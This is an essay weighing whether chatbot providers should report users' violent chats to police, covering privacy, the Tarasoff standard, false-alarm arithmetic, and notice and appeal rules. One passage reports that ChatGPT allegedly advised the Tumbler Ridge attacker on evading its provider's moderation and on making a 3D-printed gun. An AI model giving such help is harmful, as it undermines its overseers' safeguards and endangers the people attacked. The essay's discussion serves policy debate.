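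In The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence*, Tim Marple, who used to investigate misuse at OpenAI, proposes that providers file suspicious-activity reports, as banks do about transactions that may involve a crime. He thinks the police, rather than company employees, should decide which threats are credible. Yahoo's chief information security officer, Sean Zadig, replies in the same article that a company acting at law enforcement's direction might become an agent of the government. Its searches could then violate the Fourth Amendment, and a court might throw out the evidence.

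Zadig's objection is strongest against a law that orders companies to search. US law already makes providers report child sexual abuse material that they find without requiring them to look for it, and a duty to report violence could work the same way. A more practical problem with Marple's proposal is that companies might report too much. Banks file enormous numbers of reports because they risk punishment for filing too few, and Mike German, a former FBI agent, warns that police can do little with reports that aren't timely and specific.

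### Whether a life outweighs a secret

Almost everybody would give up a killer's privacy to save his victim, but a provider rarely faces so clear a choice. It sees a message that is probably harmless, and it has to apply the same policy to everyone who writes something similar, including all the people who were venting. Supporters of disclosure can answer that the *Tarasoff* court understood this and still thought disclosure was justified, and that a person in danger shouldn't have to die for other people's comfort. The strength of that answer depends on how many harmless people there are for each dangerous one.

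Passing a chat to the police reduces the user's privacy further even after a company reviewer has read it, because the police can arrest the user and the reviewer can't. Supporters of reporting are therefore not quite right when they say that the user's privacy has already gone. But once a reviewer has read a believable plan, the company has a poor reason to stay silent even if it shouldn't have been looking, just as a burglar who finds a kidnapped child in a house he is robbing should still call the police.

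Whether silence makes a company complicit depends on what its chatbot did. A bystander who keeps quiet about a crime may behave badly without taking part in it, but a provider's chatbot may have helped the user. According to IT之家, Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised the Tumbler Ridge attacker on evading OpenAI's moderation and on making a 3D-printed gun. OpenAI says the plaintiffs quote her chats selectively. If the report is accurate, the company was closer to a shopkeeper who sells somebody a rifle and then hears what it is for. Marple says OpenAI was reluctant to volunteer evidence that reflected badly on its product. A company's duty to speak will therefore sometimes be strongest when it has the most reason to stay quiet, which is a good argument against leaving the decision entirely to companies.

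An argument for privacy is that a thought isn't an act, and people need somewhere to express bad thoughts without consequences. The best reply is that a report isn't a punishment, because police can visit the user or warn somebody without anyone deciding that the user did wrong. But the prosecution in Lee County alleges that the messages themselves are a crime, which makes this reply less convincing. A legislature could let police act on a provider's report to prevent violence but bar prosecutions based only on what the user typed to the chatbot.

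People may also stop asking for help, and those frightened by their own thoughts may be the first to stop. A narrow rule about plans against particular people might deter few of the users who read it, but most users will only hear that someone was arrested for what she told a chatbot.

A police visit can also do damage. OpenAI has said it worries about unfounded reports because an interrogation can be distressing. The harm from an unpleasant visit is usually temporary, unlike the harm from a murder. But some visits go much worse, especially when armed officers meet a person in a mental health crisis.

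Finally, finding the dangerous chats means scanning all the others. I think defenders of scanning are roughly right that software doesn't invade anyone's privacy when it scans a recipe and keeps no record of it. That is less true for someone who writes about rape fantasies, addiction or rage, because the software flags those chats for a person to read. A duty to search would also threaten designs like Proton's encrypted storage or Apple's sealed servers, which are meant to prevent the company from seeing users' data. This is another reason to limit a provider's duty to what it has actually read.

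### How many harmless people get reported

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 1,000 are planning violence. Its classifier flags 90% of the planners and 0.1% of everyone else, which comes to 900 planners and about 100,000 harmless people. A reviewer who opens a flagged chat at random has less than a 1% chance of finding a real plan.

Now suppose that reviewers are very good and pass on 90% of the real plans but only 1% of the false alarms. The company reports 810 people with real plans and 1,000 harmless people, and misses 190 people with real plans. About 45% of its reports are right, which is hardly worse than the accuracy the professional bodies described to the *Tarasoff* court for therapists.

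The result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Planners reported | Harmless people reported | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 810 | 1,000 | 45% |
| Only 100 users are planning violence | 81 | 1,000 | 7% |
| Reviewers pass on 5% of false alarms | 810 | 5,000 | 14% |
| Classifier wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless users | 810 | 100 | 89% |

The third row may be the most realistic worry. The false alarms that reach a reviewer are the harmless chats that look most like dangerous ones, so they are hard to dismiss. A reviewer who fears missing the next attacker will forward more of them.

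A correct report doesn't necessarily prevent an attack, because many planners would have given up anyway and police can't always act on what they learn. If one in ten correct reports prevents an attack, the original assumptions lead to 81 prevented attacks, with about 12 mistaken reports for each. With only 100 planners, there are more than 120 mistaken reports for each prevented attack. Many people would accept 12 frightening visits to stop a shooting. More would object to 120, particularly those who expect to be visited by mistake.

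In this example, having strangers read conversations harms privacy more than mistaken reports do. Strangers read the conversations of about 100,000 harmless people, 100 times as many as get reported, and most of those people never find out.

OpenAI had 800 million weekly users by the time of The Star's article and made a little over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. Its reviewers either apply a much stricter test than the reviewers in the example or find far fewer real planners. The classifier may also miss plans that don't sound violent. Matthew Livelsberger blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel on New Year's Day 2025. Five days earlier, he had asked ChatGPT how much of an explosive he could legally buy and which phones he could activate without giving personal information. OpenAI found those chats only after the police had identified him.

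### Six kinds of conversation

A single threshold for "serious harm" would group conversations that people treat very differently in other settings. The table shows what most people would expect of someone who finds the words in a diary, a friend who hears them directly, and an American therapist.

| Conversation | Finder of a diary | Friend | Therapist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan to kill a named person | Warn the person or call the police | The same, after trying to talk the writer out of it if there is time | Protect the victim, which the law often requires |
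| Vague violent wish | Close the diary | Ask what happened | Explore it and keep it confidential |
| Suicidal thoughts | Talk to the writer or someone close to them | Stay, listen and help them find care | Assess the risk; break confidence only if the danger is serious |
| Confession to a past crime | Free to tell the police | Free to tell; a court can demand testimony | Usually keep it confidential unless someone is still in danger |
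| Violent fiction | Nothing | Perhaps offer an opinion | Nothing, unless the patient suggests it is more than fiction |
| A child in danger | Tell a parent or another safe adult | The same | Involve the parents where that is safe; report suspected abuse |

All three would speak up about a plan against a named person, even though the law rarely requires the first two to do so. The writer's privacy should count least in this case, but it is still a reason not to send the police the whole log.

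None of them would go to the police over a vague wish. If the woman who wrote about her boss's car had told her friend instead, the friend would have asked her a question. Her therapist would have spent an hour talking with her. A provider that reported her would be treating her worse than any of the people she might have told. The wish may even be unwelcome. Some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder have intrusive thoughts about hurting others that horrify them, and they may ask a chatbot for reassurance that they aren't dangerous, in messages that can look a lot like confessions.

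When a user discusses suicidal thoughts, the person whose privacy is at stake is also the person in danger. The user's own wishes therefore matter more than they would if someone else were at risk, though they aren't decisive in a crisis, and therapists don't treat them as decisive. This favours getting the user to a nurse or a counsellor before involving the police.

A confession usually involves no emergency. If a man tells a chatbot that he robbed a shop in 2019, reporting him would help punish that crime but wouldn't prevent another, and the federal emergency exception wouldn't cover it. Investigators can get a warrant if they have grounds. Privacy has to give way when somebody is still at risk, for instance when the user says he is holding a person captive. A harder case is a user who admits to a murder for which another man is in prison, because no one is about to die, but a friend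 who kept that secret would be doing something terrible.

Fiction is a hard case because dangerous people can claim to be writing it. Marple's examples of false alarms include novelists, fantasists, and researchers who invent believable threats to test how chatbots respond. A provider can usually deal with the danger by refusing to supply working instructions, whether or not the user is really writing a novel. A real person's name and home address in the story would justify a closer look.

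Children's chats deserve more intervention than adults' because children are less able to judge risks and adults already have duties towards them. The U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS ACT* (2026), a bill about chatbots and children, lists suicide, self-harm and threats of violence among the harms it covers. But if a child says that her father hits her, a parental alert would go to the person hurting her. A therapist who heard this would call child protection, so a system that can alert only parents is unsuitable for her.

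### Responses short of calling the police

A provider can respond in several ways before it tells anyone outside the company. It can have the chatbot refuse to give dangerous help and ask the user what is going on, as a friend would. This discloses nothing and suits most violent remarks. But if a reviewer later reads the answers and sends them to the police, the chatbot's questions will in effect have served as a police interview, although the user took them as kindness.

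A chatbot can go further by offering human help, and Bill C-34 would require it to interrupt the conversation to do so. The interruption will reach some people in time, but to others it will feel like being hung up on. Such offers don't always work. According to IT之家, OpenAI says that ChatGPT refused the Tumbler Ridge attacker's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. The company gives those numbers in its defence, but they are also evidence that it had a very long warning.

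A provider could let adults name a trusted contact in advance, such as a sister, whom it would call if a conversation became alarming. This would let someone who knows whether the user always talks like that judge the situation. It would also keep the information with a recipient the user had chosen, which matters under contextual integrity. This approach works best for suicidal thoughts. It can go badly wrong with threats, because people often threaten those closest to them, and a man might have named the girlfriend he now wants to kill.

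Banning an account may not keep the user off the service. The Tumbler Ridge attacker opened a second account after her ban, Weichel reports. OpenAI says she later complained about a new version of ChatGPT, said she would switch to another AI tool and then used ChatGPT over 90% less. A company that bans a dangerous user may therefore be moving the conversation to a competitor that is unaware of it. A ban makes sense when the user is getting useful help from the model. Otherwise, it is a way for the company to end its involvement. A reviewer who considers someone dangerous enough to ban for planning violence should have to record why nobody outside the company needs to know.

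A provider should contact the police when the user seems likely to hurt an identifiable person and no milder step would protect that person. In some places it could ask for a mental health crisis team instead. The provider usually can't warn the victim because it may have only a first name, but the police can find out who the person is. The provider should also tell the police what it doesn't know, for instance that reviewers have seen no sign that the user owns a gun.

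### Notice, thresholds, appeals and published counts

Therapists commonly explain the limits of confidentiality at the first session, before the patient has said anything dangerous. A chatbot provider could do the same with a sentence in the chat, such as "If you tell me you plan to hurt someone, our staff may read this and contact the police." This warning would deter some people planning violence and some who only wanted to talk, but it would answer the complaint that a friendly chatbot tricks users into confessing. The wording should be specific, because a user who reads only that "conversations may be monitored" can't tell which remarks could be reported.

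With a published threshold, reviewers would also know what to look for. The *Tarasoff* conditions are a sensible starting point: an identifiable victim, a risk of death or serious injury, and some sign that the user means it, such as a weapon, a route or a date. The victim could be a school as well as a person. As Tumbler Ridge showed, the threshold shouldn't require the attack to be imminent. US law limits how far a company can relax that requirement, because the emergency exception covers dangers that require disclosure "without delay". A provider could honestly believe that a detailed plan with no date meets this standard, but it would be harder to believe that a long fascination with guns does.

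A user can't appeal an emergency report before it is made. An appeal afterwards could still let her explain the messages, have the provider correct what it told the police, and get a wrongly closed account back. The provider would therefore need to tell her about the report once it was safe. Marple's comparison with banks is unhelpful here, because US law forbids a bank from telling customers that it has reported them.

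Published counts would replace some of the invented numbers above with real ones. Bill C-34 would make providers tell the regulator how many times they notified the police and which forces they notified, though the public version of their plans would leave out the circumstances. From July 2027, California will require companion chatbot operators to report yearly to its Office of Suicide Prevention without identifying users, according to the California Assembly. Neither requirement would show how many of the people reported were harmless.

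One provision of the Stored Communications Act comes closer to requiring a count of false alarms. PolicyRisk explains that the US attorney general must tell Congress each year how many accounts the Justice Department received content from through emergency disclosures, and must summarise the reasons for disclosure in cases where the investigation ended without charges. But the requirement covers only the Justice Department, so it wouldn't include a report to a city police force, like the one about the man in San Francisco.
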